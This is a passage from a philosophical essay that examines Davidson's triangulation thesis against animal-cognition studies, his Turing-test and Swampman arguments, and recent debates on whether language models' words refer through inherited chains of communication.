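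Davidson seems to need the stronger version in both respects. Ludwig doubts that we should accept it, because we judge what concepts people have by what they can do, not by how they came to be able to do it. On the weakest version, a thinker must be able to communicate but need never have done so, which Montminy also concluded about Crusoe. This makes no difference for animals, because if only communication can provide occasions for using the concept of error, a creature that cannot communicate has no beliefs on any version.

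But Ludwig thinks you can have occasions to use the concept of belief without another person. Suppose you see a man standing on a hillside. You walk towards him for two minutes, look again, and find a small withered tree. You know that men don't turn into trees and that trees don't take root within minutes, so you give up the belief that there was a man. You have had two perspectives on the same hillside at different times, and one of them was wrong. Ludwig notes that you could revise your belief this way without having the concept of belief. But if you had the concept, this would be an occasion to use it, and nobody else was involved.

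A second perspective could also belong to a creature with which you share no language. The person at the window sees that the dog is barking up the wrong tree and understands its behaviour better by supposing that it has made a mistake. Davidson could object that the dog has no beliefs and so cannot be mistaken. Ludwig replies that Davidson's argument cannot assume this, because it is what the argument was supposed to prove.

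Davidson discusses a case very close to the lone walker on the hillside. The philosopher Donald Weiss imagined Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet, who hatches on Earth and grows up alone while people observe him through one-way mirrors. Arthur heats a piece of metal and tries to hammer it into shape, but fails twice, even though he is more careful the second time. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, piles a lot of wood on the fire and heats the metal again. This time it yields. Weiss took this to be strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson objects that Weiss's description assumes what it should prove, but he agrees that the answer depends on whether Arthur was surprised. If he was, he had beliefs and reflected on them. Since Arthur has no language and has never met anyone, Davidson must say that he was not surprised, even if he looked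 it. His only ground for saying so is the claim that language is necessary for belief, which he had admitted he could not prove.

### Experiments on doubt and error

No real animal has done what Arthur does, but psychologists have tested whether animals respond to their own uncertainty. *The Uncertain Response in the Bottlenosed Dolphin* (J. David Smith and colleagues, 1995) describes a dolphin trained to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. It could skip a trial by pressing a third paddle, which it did mostly for tones just below 2,100 hertz, where it could barely hear the difference. A sceptic can say that the dolphin had simply learned to avoid tones that seldom earned it a fish.

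Robert Hampton's *Rhesus Monkeys Know When They Remember* (2001) makes that explanation harder to give. Two monkeys each saw a picture on a screen. After a delay, they could take or decline a memory test, in which they had to find the same picture among four. A correct answer earned a peanut, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining earned a food pellet, which they liked less than a peanut. On a third of the trials, they had to take the test. The monkeys chose before they saw the four pictures, so they couldn't be avoiding pictures that looked difficult. Both did better on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take. When Hampton showed no picture at the start, leaving nothing to remember, both declined more often.

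Davidson could accept all of this. A monkey can respond to a faint memory just as it responds to a faint sound, and neither response requires it to think that one of its beliefs may be false. Hampton's monkeys keep track of how well they remember, which requires less than understanding that a belief can be false.

An experiment with great apes comes closer to what Davidson asked for. In *Great Apes Anticipate That Other Individuals Will Act According to False Beliefs*, Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2016) showed films to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and recorded where they looked. In one film, a person in an ape costume hits a man and hides in one of two haystacks while the man watches. While the man is away, the attacker moves to the other haystack and then leaves the scene. The man returns with a stick. Of the 30 apes that looked towards either haystack in anticipation,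 20 looked first at the one where the man would wrongly expect the attacker to be. That result alone could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, with a stone hidden in one of two boxes, 17 of 22 apes looked first at the box the man would wrongly choose, which is much less likely to be due to chance.

Davidson's best answer would be that the apes predicted a movement without attributing a belief. They might have learned that people search for a thing where they last saw it. Kano and colleagues tested something close to this in 2019. They let apes handle a barrier that looked solid from a distance but, for some of the apes, was see-through from close up. For the rest, it was solid. The apes then watched a film in which a man stood behind a similar barrier while somebody moved the object he wanted. Only the apes that knew the barrier as solid expected him to search in the wrong place.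 All of them watched the same film, so the difference must have come from their own experience with the barrier.

A rule about movements could still cover this result, but it would have to include what the man could and couldn't see, which comes close to the contrast that Davidson thought only speakers could grasp. These experiments don't show that apes have the concept of objective truth, but they weaken his remark that he had no idea how a creature could arrive at it without language, because they suggest where to look for an answer. His conclusion depends on two premises that he asserted without proof, and there are serious objections to both. The oak tree example supports a more modest claim, that animals have fewer and coarser thoughts than speakers do, and this is the strongest part of his case.

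### Is there anything between a school of fish and a conversation?

Davidson recognises primitive triangulation and triangulation with full linguistic communication, but nothing in between. Bar-On objects that this would leave human thought without an intelligible natural history, a consequence she calls "continuity skepticism". Even if no existing animal has propositional thoughts like ours, she argues, that doesn't rule out genuine forerunners of them.

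The most familiar alternative is the philosopher Paul Grice's account, which explains the meaning of words by the intentions of speakers. On this account, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to have an effect on a hearer and intends the hearer to recognise that intention. Creatures would then need very complex thoughts before they had any language. Bar-On finds this hardly more believable than Davidson's view, since it replaces the puzzle of how language began with an equally difficult one about how such thoughts began.

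Her own suggestion, which she had developed with Matthew Priselac in "Triangulation and the Beasts" (2011), starts from expressive communication, such as yelps, growls and bared teeth. A dog that growls at a stranger shows that it is angry and at whom. A second dog can pick up both the anger and its target and act accordingly, which is more than turning when its neighbour turns. Yet neither dog needs to form a proposition or work out what the other intends, as it would in conversation.

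Davidson would say that the second dog still doesn't treat the first as having a view of the stranger that could be mistaken. He may be right, and Bar-On offers her account only as an outline. But her account doesn't need dogs to grasp error, because she aims to describe something that could have developed into such a grasp. That precursor fits neither of Davidson's two categories.

Human infants go through a stage of this sort. Christensen (2025), in *Situated psychology as triangulated*, draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's finding that young infants mostly ignore people while handling objects and ignore objects while dealing with people. At around nine months they begin to combine the two. They look where adults are looking, check how adults react, and handle objects as they have seen adults do. A child may reach for its cup and get it, then reach for the candle beside the cup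 and be told "no" because the flame would burn the child. Christensen thinks the child thus begins to encounter right and wrong before it can put a claim into words. He accepts that such a child cannot yet justify anything it does, because justification takes language with a propositional structure.

Stopping a child from touching a candle may not teach it anything about truth, since a "no" can forbid an action without correcting a belief. A parent who says "no, that's a horse" is correcting a belief. But the child responds to both in much the same setting, so the first probably has something to do with how it comes to understand the second.

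### Animals that people have taught to talk

A few animals have spent years with people who talked to them, corrected them and rewarded them for using words, which makes them the nearest living parallel to a language model shaped by human speakers. The psychologist Irene Pepperberg began working with Alex, a grey parrot, in 1977. She reports in *The Alex Studies* (1999) that he learned names for about fifty objects, seven colours and five shapes. When shown two objects and asked what was the same or different about them, he could answer with the word for colour, shape or material, or say "none", and he was right about 80 per cent of the time.

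Her teaching method was itself a triangle. One person held up an object that Alex wanted and asked another person what it was. The second person received the object if he answered correctly, but if he deliberately gave a wrong answer, the first person scolded him and took the object away. The two then changed places, and Alex could join in. Alex therefore watched people correct each other about an object all three could see, and they then corrected him in the same way.

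The bonobo Kanzi picked up his first symbols as an infant, while researchers were trying to teach them to his adoptive mother. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues (1993), in *Language Comprehension in Ape and Child*, gave him 660 spoken requests, many of them for odd things that nobody had asked him to do before. In most trials he couldn't see the speaker, so he couldn't take hints from her face or hands. Kanzi carried out 72 per cent of the requests correctly, compared with 66 per cent for a two-year-old girl who heard the same sentences.

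Davidson warned that people easily deceive themselves into thinking a child is talking when it makes sounds that would mean something from an adult, and he said they have done the same with chimpanzees. He also proposed measuring how developed a system of signs is by the kinds of words it contains. A system with only names and predicates has a finite number of sentences, and he thought it barely merits the term "language". Words like "and" and "not" let a speaker form an endless number of new sentences. Davidson thought we get positive evidence that a speaker is attributing properties to objects only when the language includes "some" and "all", and that only then is it expressive enough for what we call thought.

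Alex and Kanzi produced little beyond the lowest of these levels. Kanzi understood far more than he could say, and most of what he said was a request, which gives a listener few chances to tell him he is wrong about something. Language models handle "some" and "all" easily, so they score far above both animals on this measure. But to use this measure, we have to assume that a speaker's words are already about objects. When Alex said "key", there was usually a key in front of him, and he got to hold it if he was right.

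## What did Davidson say about computers that can converse?

Alex and Kanzi had few words, but the things they had words for were usually close at hand. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, considered the reverse case, a computer that answers questions in fluent English while the questioner cannot see how its words relate to things in the world. He discussed this case in "Turing's Test" (1990) and developed the subject further in "Representation and Interpretation" (1990). No machine then could converse as language models do now, but the two essays explain what such a machine would need before Davidson would say that it thinks.

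### A test that a pebble can enter

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. As Davidson describes it, an interrogator types questions to a woman and a computer, both out of sight, and tries to tell from their typed replies which is which. The woman tries to help him, and the computer runs a program meant to deceive him. The computer's score is the percentage of rounds in which he takes it for the woman. Turing predicted that by the year 2000 a computer would have at least a 30 per cent chance of fooling an average interrogator in a five-minute interview. Davidson thought the prediction was probably right but wanted to know whether the game is a good test for thought.

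Davidson points out that anything can play Turing's imitation game. Even a pebble, wired up to give no response, would get a score, and perhaps not a bad one, because the interrogator might take it for an especially truculent woman. It is also unclear how to judge a computer that the interrogator chose over the woman every time. Turing would have to call this a win, but one could equally call it a failure to imitate human thinking, since a perfect imitation would be chosen only about half the time.

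Real contests have shown that a program can score well even when its answers are incoherent. In *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing*, a Turkish article on Davidson and machine intelligence, Akoğlan (2024) recounts that a program called PC Therapist convinced five of the ten judges that it was human at the first Loebner Prize contest in 1991. Its programmer had made it whimsical, so the judges attributed its incoherent answers to a playful personality.

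Davidson changed the test because tricks can fool even a shrewd interrogator for a while, and because something might think even if nobody would mistake it for a person. He removed the woman and left a single object at the other end of the line. The interrogator has to decide whether that object is thinking.

### Whose thought is behind the answers?

Davidson sympathised with Turing's decision to hide the machine in his test. If Davidson learned that his best friend had hatched from an egg, he would probably still think the friend could think. If the friend turned out to be made of silicon, he would change his mind about what people can be made of but still regard the friend as a person. He also didn't mind that the test relies on outward evidence. We have to judge other people's minds from outward evidence too, so if it can never settle whether a machine thinks, it can't settle the question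 for people either.

Davidson objected that Turing left out too much of the outward evidence. Usually we can tell that something thinks without knowing what it thinks, because we can see that it is a human being. A terminal hides this, so the interrogator can find out that the object thinks only by finding out what it thinks, which requires working out what it means by the words on the screen.

Davidson says that if an object's answers are in good English, fit the questions and show an apparent knowledge of the world, this can't be an accident, and thought must be responsible. But the thought needn't be the object's own. Somebody might be typing the replies in another room. Even if the interrogator knows that nobody is, a programmer may have done the thinking beforehand.

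The simplest machine of this sort would hold ready-made answers. A programmer who knows about cows stores "They eat grass" as the reply to "What do cows eat?", and the machine looks it up. Davidson's description also covers a more flexible machine, whose programmer has supplied connections between words. In both cases the programmer supplied the meaning of the words on the screen, and the machine means nothing by them, just as the heat-seeking missile's supposed desire to destroy an aeroplane belonged to its designers.

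Language models don't fit this description neatly. Their developers write the training procedure but not the answers, and nobody chooses the connections between words that end up in the weights. If the thought behind a model's answers belongs to somebody else, it most likely belongs to the people who wrote its training text, most of whom never had such a machine in mind.

Akoğlan compares Davidson's argument with the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room and follows a manual for combining Chinese characters. His replies convince people outside that he understands Chinese. Searle concluded that handling symbols isn't the same as understanding them, and that a machine that understood would need causal powers equal to those of a brain. Davidson also distinguishes syntax, the rules for arranging symbols, from semantics,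 the relations between symbols and the world. But he thinks the interrogator needs to see more of what happens outside the machine, and he doesn't require anything brain-like inside it.

### Bringing the machine into the open

So Davidson altered the test again. The interrogator may now look at the machine and watch it deal with objects. If a dog walks into the room, he can check whether "That's a dog" appears on the screen, and whether the machine stops saying so when the dog leaves. The interrogator needs to know how the machine's answers depend on things they can both observe. Davidson describes this as a three-way interaction among the machine, the interrogator and a shared world, which is the same structure as triangulation.

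Davidson thinks the machine's body matters once the interrogator can see it. The machine must respond to many of the features of the world that the interrogator notices, and the interrogator must be able to tell that it does. Davidson allows that Turing may have been right to see little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial skin. If the machine and the interrogator differ too much in what they can perceive, or in size, mobility or the ability to show feeling, the differences will limit both communication and thought. They needn't have the same sense organs, though, since blind people can perceive the same things that sighted people do.

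Davidson admits that he doesn't know how closely a machine would have to resemble a person in order to think. He suggests treating the capacity for thought as a matter of degree, as we do with a developing child. This is hard to reconcile with his view that nothing can have one thought without having many related ones, but it makes it easier to describe something that is partway to having a mind.

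Even an interrogator who can see everything the machine does may be unable to tell whether it thinks. Suppose it says "That's a dog" whenever somebody asks and there is a dog nearby. We could assume that a person who did this had learned the word from experience of dogs. But an engineer may have fitted the machine yesterday with a camera and a program that produces the sentence whenever a dog comes into range. The machine's answers may therefore depend on someone else's knowledge of dogs rather than its own.

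Davidson borrows an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that what a speaker means depends on the speaker's past. He imagines a man who has never seen or heard of a dog but has met many creatures that look exactly like dogs, which Davidson calls "cogs". When this man meets a real dog, he says "That's a dog". He is mistaken, because his word "dog" applies to cogs. He behaves as we do but means something different because his past is different. Davidson says that a computer that has never experienced a dog cannot mean dog by "dog" either, and he sees no reason to think it means anything at all.

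Davidson adds some everyday examples. You can't remember the American Civil War if you were born long after it, however much you have heard about it. And you don't know a person you have never seen, spoken to or corresponded with. Including correspondence leaves room for getting to know someone through text alone, although people who write letters have usually encountered plenty of other people and things directly.

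This does not rule out understanding a machine's mind. We can learn a great deal about a person's past from a brief look, but we may have to watch a machine until we have seen some of its history for ourselves. Davidson concludes that an artefact could think, but only if a human interpreter could understand its thinking. For that, it would have to resemble a person physically in important ways and have an appropriate history.

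### What a designer would have to add

In "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson considers thought from a designer's point of view. People are physical objects that obey physical laws, so he sees no reason in principle why somebody couldn't build an object that thinks. He asks what we could take away from a person and still have a thinker, and what we would have to add to a computer to get one.

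Davidson held that a thinker doesn't need the usual origin or the usual materials. He says he wouldn't change his mind about the mental powers of the philosopher Daniel Dennett if he learned that Dennett was made of silicon chips, and that reconstituted orange juice would do if it could work in the same way. Size and shape matter only if they get in the way of communicating beliefs, feelings and intentions. But a thinker does need the right kind of history. It must have learned a great deal, and it can't have a thought about squid unless the thought "somehow traces back causally to appropriate samples".

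The word "somehow" may help the case for language models. People who had seen squid wrote some of the sentences about squid in a model's training text, so squid indirectly caused those sentences. But Davidson goes on to say that the thinker needs a history of causal interactions with objects of the relevant sort, and it isn't clear that processing sentences about squid counts as interacting with squid.

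Davidson thinks we are speaking metaphorically when we say that a computer plays chess. To play, you have to want to win, or at least understand winning, which requires some idea of rules, games and what it is to win at other things. You also need other desires that can compete with the desire to win. Similarly, a computer can tell us that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays, but it doesn't know this unless it knows what a flight is, where Turin is and that Tuesday is a day of the week. Davidson is willing to say that the computer represents the departure time, but not that it has a belief about the time until it contains much of the basic information that people have.

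A language model comes much closer to meeting this demand than any computer Davidson knew, because its training text covers flights, Turin and the days of the week. It does less well on desires. Davidson says ordinary desires are shaped by experience and grow stale with repeated frustration, but a model whose weights stay fixed can't tire of losing at chess from one conversation to the next.

According to Davidson, the people who designed a thinking machine wouldn't necessarily know what it was thinking. Somebody could copy a person molecule by molecule and know everything about the copy's chemistry without knowing what it thinks. Knowing the machine's program wouldn't be enough either, because a program is a set of rules for handling symbols and doesn't specify what the symbols stand for.

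Davidson compares the limits of syntax to those of a drowsy man who is counting sheep and has forgotten the words "sheep" and "goat". After twelve animals, he can still list the goats as numbers 3, 9, 10 and 11. But he can't say that goats in general have horns, because his numbers apply only to the animals he has already counted. Syntax can likewise be used to pick out each sentence of a language, including each true one, but not to explain what makes a sentence true.

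Davidson supports this with the logician Alfred Tarski's proof that a language about as expressive as English cannot define truth for its own sentences. The proof doesn't show that a machine running a program has no semantics, and Davidson is careful not to claim that it does.

His other reason is the principle of charity, which requires an interpreter to find a speaker largely rational. Physics has no such requirement. Davidson therefore thinks the only way to tell whether a device has beliefs is to try to interpret its behaviour as we would a person's.

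Radical interpretation can be less restrictive. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts Davidson's interpreter, who has only behaviour to go on, with the philosopher David Lewis's, who can also use facts about what happens inside the thinker. For an artificial neural network, these facts would include its weights, its activations (the values its units take as it processes an input), its inputs and outputs, and its history. Davidson could welcome the extra evidence, but he would insist that activations alone can't show that a pattern linked to the word "dog" has anything to do with dogs. To find that out, Lewis's interpreter would also have to use the network's history, which is what Davidson wanted the judge to know about.

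### Swampman

In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), published three years before these essays, Davidson imagined someone who has everything a thinker needs except a history. Davidson is standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. It reduces his body to its elements and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house, and nobody can tell that he isn't Davidson. He seems to greet Davidson's friends in English and to write articles on radical interpretation.

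But Davidson insists that Swampman differs from him. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them. He can't mean what Davidson means by "house", because he didn't learn the word in a setting that would give it that meaning. Davidson even says he doesn't see how Swampman can mean anything by the sounds he makes, or have any thoughts.

Davidson doesn't object to Swampman's strange origin, since he says in a footnote that an object created by accident or by design could think. He adds that Swampman only needs time to acquire a causal history. This history requirement applies to machines as much as to Swampman.

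Davidson thinks that two physically identical bodies can differ in what they think, because we identify beliefs partly by what caused them. He compares this to sunburn. Two people's skin may be in exactly the same condition, but if something other than the sun burned one of them, only the other is sunburnt. Sunburn is still a condition of the skin, though we identify it by its cause, and Davidson thinks that beliefs are in the head in the same sense.

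Many philosophers find Davidson's verdict on Swampman very hard to believe. The case also threatens teleosemantics, a family of theories on which what a mental state is about depends on the function that evolution or learning has given it. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an informal survey in which colleagues named Swampman as their main reason for not accepting such a theory. They thought it wildly implausible that Swampman's mental states would have no content. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* calls people who share this reaction "Swampman intuitionists".

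Davidson's own method seems to support them. A radical interpreter would have no trouble interpreting Swampman, who says "house" when he can see a house. *Swampman, response-dependence, and meaning* (2012) credits Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig with noticing this tension, but argues that it is deeper than they recognized, because the story sets two incompatible accounts of meaning against each other. Swampman's words have meaning as soon as he speaks if words mean what a good interpreter could take them to mean, but not until later if their meaning depends on how the speaker came to use them.

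The sunburn comparison shows that Davidson's verdict is consistent, but not that it is true. We use beliefs to explain what people do. When Swampman walks to Davidson's house, supposing that he believes he lives there would help us predict his next steps, just as well as it did for Davidson. Davidson could reply, as he did about the missile, that a useful explanation may still be false. But this reply is harder to accept for Swampman, because he is far more like us than a missile is.

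Swampman is also an imperfect analogy for a language model. He has no past, but he has eyes and hands and could start getting to know houses and people right away. A text-only model has had long training, but only on text. Someone who credits Swampman with thoughts because he is ready to deal with houses and friends the way Davidson did need not credit the model with thoughts too.

### Do missing causal ties remove thought or only some thoughts?

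Davidson moves quickly from saying that Swampman can't mean what he means by "house" to saying that Swampman may have no thoughts at all. Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, objects to a similar step in the argument about computers. His example is Robo-John, a machine formed by chance in a sandstorm that answers every question just as a man called John would. Kuczynski agrees that Robo-John can't mean Plato by "Plato", since nothing connects the machine with Plato. He also agrees with Davidson that behaving like a thinker isn't enough to make something one. But he thinks that something without the relevant causal ties would lack only some concepts and could still think.

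Kuczynski imagines a brain in a vat that receives the same stimulation as a normal brain but has no contact with the usual objects. It can't think about Socrates or water, but he thinks it could obviously dream, and he counts dreaming as thinking. When you dream of a unicorn, you aren't thinking about any real animal, but you still seem to grasp that there is a four-legged creature moving about.

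One could object that the brain lacks the concept of a leg for the same reason it lacks the concept of Socrates. Kuczynski replies that we define legs by what they do, so you can have the concept if you know what legs do, even if you have never been in contact with one. He adds that a duplicate of your brain would be as good at mathematics as you are.

Davidson has a good answer to the dream. Someone who dreams of a unicorn has usually come across horses and horns. As with the guanacos, Davidson requires direct contact only somewhere in the foundations of a person's thought and language, so a single concept acquired without it is not a counterexample. The example of legs doesn't help Kuczynski much either, because knowing what legs do requires concepts such as animal, ground and walking, and the brain has had no more contact with animals or the ground than with legs. Kuczynski also can't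 assume that the brain dreams about anything, since Davidson would doubt this for the same reason he doubts that Swampman has thoughts.

Mathematical thought is harder for Davidson to explain. Kuczynski suggests that a brain in a vat could at least grasp propositions that involve no objects or kinds of object in space and time, which he thinks probably include those of logic and mathematics. Davidson could appeal to holism and say that nobody has beliefs about numbers without many beliefs about other things. But it isn't obvious why a creature would need to have encountered dogs or tables to grasp that seven is a prime number.

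Kuczynski's fallback is that if a brain in a vat really can't grasp any propositions, then intelligence must be something other than the ability to handle propositions, because a duplicate of Einstein's brain in a vat would surely not be stupid. Davidson could accept this and call Einstein's duplicate or a language model intelligent without crediting it with beliefs. But he still needs to show that thought requires a foundation in direct contact with things, and for that he has to rely on his argument about common causes, which has the difficulties that Ludwig and Montminy found.

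### Does the machine not think, or can we not tell?

Kuczynski takes Davidson to have concluded that Turing's machine doesn't think, but Akoğlan reads him as saying that a conversation at a terminal can't show whether it does. On Akoğlan's reading, Davidson doesn't rule out that machines will someday think, or that we could find out whether they do.

Akoğlan applies this to language models, which learn only from language and lack the experience of the outside world that Davidson thinks using a language requires. Akoğlan doesn't conclude that they don't think, since they might have their own kind of intelligence that we can't detect. Even if a model passed Turing's test to everyone's satisfaction, whether it thinks would remain an open question until people and the model could be observed together in a shared world. Akoğlan mentions robots and models with several senses as possible ways to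 do this.

"Turing's Test" gives good evidence for this reading. Davidson says there that the test can't provide enough information to decide whether an object thinks. But the interrogator in that essay doesn't know where the machine came from, whereas we know roughly how developers make a text-only model. In "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson says that an artefact cannot have thoughts unless it has learned from causal interactions with the world. If training on text doesn't count as learning of that kind, then on his view a text-only model has no thoughts, and we can know this without observing it. He also says that what we could not interpret is not thought, which rules out beliefs that we could never detect even in principle.

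A judge who doesn't know the machine's past should therefore answer "We can't tell." For people who do know it, the answer depends on whether training on human writing is the right kind of history. Philosophers who don't share Davidson's starting point may consider other evidence. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, for example, examines models' internal representations and dispositions to act.

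### Four requirements

Taken together with Davidson's essays on animals and on triangulation, his remarks about machines give four requirements that a language model would have to meet:

1. **Common cause.** The model and another creature respond to the same object or event in the world.
2. **Mutual response.** Each of them also responds to the other's responses to that object or event.
3. **Communication with a grasp of error.** They tell each other things that either could deny, and each understands that what it believes may not be so.
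4. **History.** The model has had enough dealings of these kinds in the past to connect its words and thoughts with the world.

The list omits a humanlike body because Davidson wanted one only so that the machine and its interpreter could respond to the same things and notice each other doing so. It also omits having many beliefs and desires, which Davidson requires of any thinker, because that requirement is part of what he means by thought and doesn't describe how a creature comes to be in a triangle.

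A critic can drop the history requirement more easily than the others. If Montminy is right that a thinker need only be capable of triangulating, a model could meet the condition without having triangulated before. The first three requirements also have to be met together. It wouldn't be enough for a model to respond to a cow in one setting and to a person's corrections about something else in another. When the parent at the fence says "no, that's a horse", the correction is about the animal that prompted the child's word, and the child can look at it again.

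## Does learning from human text pass on the social setting that thought needs?

A text-only model has never stood at a fence with anyone, but many of the people whose writing it learned from have. Perhaps the model needn't triangulate for itself, if it takes over words that other people have already connected with the world. This inheritance argument goes as follows:

1. The people who wrote the training text learned their first words from others, in the presence of things they could both perceive.
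2. Training makes a model's use of a word depend on how those people used it.
3. People also get most of their vocabulary from other people's words, without meeting what the words stand for. Nobody alive has met Julius Caesar.
4. So a word's connection with the world can pass from one user to another through language alone.
5. So it can pass to a model.

Step 3 gives the argument much of its force. Anyone who says that a model's "cow" can't be about cows because the model has never seen one has to explain why a historian's "Caesar" is about Caesar, since the historian never saw him either. Philosophers who have applied the argument to language models mostly use it to show that a model's words refer, not that the model thinks.

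### Following one name from a person to a model

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) compares two identical strings. Ants crawling through sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same words. The ants' trail doesn't mean anything, though you can read a meaning into it. Luke has said something false about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved this.

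Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a single sentence about him, which contained this mistake. If "Peano" in Luke's message referred to whoever fits his beliefs, it would refer to Gödel, and the message would be true. Since it is false, something other than his beliefs must connect his word with Peano. The usual explanation comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who traced a name back through a chain of users:

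1. Somebody gives a baby the name, and the people around him use it for him.
2. Colleagues who know him as an adult use the name in articles. Readers who have never met him start using it for the person the colleagues were writing about.
3. Some of those readers write textbooks and web pages, from which others learn the name. Mistakes about what Peano did may creep in, but the name still leads back to him.
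4. Luke reads one of these pages and sends his message.
5. A developer puts the same page into a model's training text, and the model later produces the same false sentence.

A person and a language model can learn a name from the same text. A common objection is that the model's words still don't refer to anything, because the model receives only strings of symbols, and the form of a string can't determine what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings have "natural histories", which can determine what the strings refer to even if the model knows nothing about those histories.

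The same holds for words for kinds of things. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", we take the remark as false. Their word still refers to beeches, partly because of its history and partly because they defer to others, using the word with whatever meaning it has for experts or for the people they got it from. Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses them. Its ordinary-looking conversation is some evidence that it does, but they leave the question open.

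Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, goes further and argues that many of the expressions models produce do refer, and to the same things as ours. Koch assumes that models have no mental states, which is a problem because Kripke said that someone who receives a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they got it from did. If you hear "Napoleon" and use it to name your pet aardvark, you have started a new practice.

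Koch thinks that such intentions matter only because they keep the old practice going. People are free to use a name differently, so they need an intention when they first learn it. After that, it is enough that they don't intend to depart from the practice. A model has no such freedom, because its developers built it to use words as they are used in its training text. Its design therefore keeps the practice going, as an intention does for a person.

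In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green calls this strategy needlessly controversial. Models process words very differently from people, and a model can't describe a beach ball in front of it as red, as the writer of a training text might have. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that the comparison concerns what models are built to do, not how they do it. The causal theory was also meant to explain how people can refer to things they can't recognise.

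This is a good reply to Green, but the model's design doesn't guarantee as much continuity as Koch needs. If a user tells a chatbot that her aardvark is called Napoleon, the chatbot will use the name for the aardvark until the conversation ends. Koch could say that it is then continuing the user's practice instead of the historians'. That seems right, but the model's design allows for both, so something about the conversation has to determine which practice it is continuing.

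### Does borrowing a name take an intention?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept that someone can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. But they agree with Kripke that borrowing a name requires an intention, and they argue that a model can't have one.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is the word "bat". Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If so, her intention settles which kind of bat she was talking about, even if her audience has a better interpretation. They extend this to all words, because any set of sounds or marks could belong to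 countless possible languages.

The intention needn't be conscious, since a child can use words meaningfully without ever having thought about conventions. For Sita to have it, it's enough that her concept of the animal, rather than the equipment, leads her to say "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have even implicit intentions of this kind. Tokens often don't match meaningful units of language, and a model starts with the same vector (a string of numbers) for "bat" in either sense. The same type of network can also learn from images, proteins or brain scans, so they doubt that anything in it represents its data as language.

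The point about vectors is weaker than it looks, because although each token starts with a fixed vector, the model's later layers change that vector based on the other tokens. The vector for "bat" after a passage about caves will differ from the one after a passage about cricket, and the difference affects what the model produces next. If an implicit intention is just an internal state that is specific to one meaning and leads to the word, a model could have something close to it.

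Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still make their more general claim, that vectors are open to as many interpretations as the words themselves. On this view, nothing inside a model makes one of its vectors about flying mammals. But externalists say much the same about people. The man who had met only cogs could be just like us on the inside, and his word "dog" still wouldn't apply to dogs. So the general claim doesn't show that a model is worse off than a person.

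Names shared by many people are a harder problem for the inheritance argument. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a proposal by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that a system's word refers to the dominant source of the information the system associates with it. On this proposal, if most of what a model has learned about "Muhammad" comes from texts about the boxer Muhammad Ali, a chatbot that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score would be talking about Ali.

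A defender can reply that the name in this conversation comes from the customer's own file and messages. But then we need a reason to count the file, rather than the training text, as the source that matters. This resembles Davidson's problem about the many causes of a child's saying "cow". Mandelkern and Linzen can answer someone who says that a model receives only form, and Koch can explain how a name might keep its reference without an intention to keep it. Neither reply gives a general rule for which of a name's histories counts on a given occasion. In Sita's case, though, we can appeal to what she had in mind.

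### Designers in place of the chain

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler (2025) agrees with Koch that models can produce true and false sentences but denies that a chain of communication reaches the models. He argues that training uses people's posts only as data about which words tend to follow which. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where what Kant meant by his sentences doesn't affect the count. Wheeler supports his description with ChatGPT's output about its own workings. This adds little, because he grants that the program can't observe those workings and only repeats published accounts.

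The comparison with counting "and" is misleading, because which words tend to follow "Peano" depends on what people wrote about Peano, and that depends partly on what he did. So a causal path runs from Peano to the model's weights, even if the training procedure handles only statistics. Wheeler could still deny that this path is a chain of *communication*, since nobody passed the name to the model as one speaker passes it to another. That difference could matter if Mandelkern and Linzen are right that what counts is membership of a linguistic community.

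Wheeler's own account relies on what the designers intended. A thermostat that reads "70.3 F" displays a truth, although it has no intentions, because somebody designed it to display the temperature. Similarly, ChatGPT's designers intended it to produce true and relevant answers, and they largely succeeded. An exact duplicate of the program that, like Swampman, came about by accident would not produce truths.

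Hattiangadi and Schoubye's demand for an intention is easier to meet if the designers' intention counts, but Wheeler's answer covers only systems built for the right purpose. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, imagine two teams who make the same model. One team wants sentence probabilities to use in another program, and the other wants a chatbot. They say it would be odd if only the chatbot's sentences meant something.

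Accounts also differ over what names refer to. Wheeler thinks that ChatGPT treats a name as something like a detailed description and works out who best fits it. For most names, this picks out the same person as Kripke's chain. But if a model's only information about Peano were Luke's false sentence, Gödel would fit the description best. Luke's message was supposed to show that a name can refer to someone the speaker's description doesn't fit.

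### What can a photocopier pass on?

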